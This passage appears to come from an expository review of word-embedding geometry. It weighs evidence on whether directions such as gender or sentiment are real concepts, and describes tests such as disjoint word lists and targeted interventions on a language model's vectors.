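Freenor and Alvarez prove that any two small changes, treated as short arcs on a sphere, give nearly the same result in either order. They count this as strong evidence that the changes act like vector addition, but the proof also covers random arcs, so it isn't specific evidence about negation or politeness. They conclude that claims about universal operations need substantial qualification. When they carried the changes over from one embedding model to another, the average cosine was 0.80 to 0.82 for English but only 0.63 to 0.66 for Zulu.

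### Weighing the readings

The geometry of word embeddings necessarily reflects which words appear near each other, because training uses nothing else. This correctly implies that a gender direction or a circle of months can survive the removal of the most obvious sentences from the training text, and that a shape in the vectors follows from a regularity in the co-occurrence counts.

How much the direction depends on the word list varies from case to case. One way to measure this is to compute the direction twice, using lists that different people chose and that share no words, and then compare the two sets of scores for all the other words. If the scores agree, the contrast extends across the vocabulary. First names by gender would probably pass this test. Winter against summer might too, but that line would still give an incomplete picture of the months, so the researcher also has to look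 for structure at right angles to it.

The claim that a direction is a stored concept is harder to support. Densifier can gather sentiment into one coordinate, which shows that the information is compact and usable, but sentiment gets its own axis only after someone chooses to look for it. Other subspaces may represent a concept equally well, as with gender in BERT, and whether two concepts look separate depends on the choice of inner product. A table of word vectors also contains nothing that uses one direction rather than another.

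In a language model, the claim can be tested by checking whether later layers use the direction. The concept lens is a partial test, since it starts from components that the model already uses. A stronger test would change only the part of a vector that lies in the proposed subspace. With the vector for *Athens*, for example, the model's answers about the city should change as predicted while its spelling of the name stays the same.
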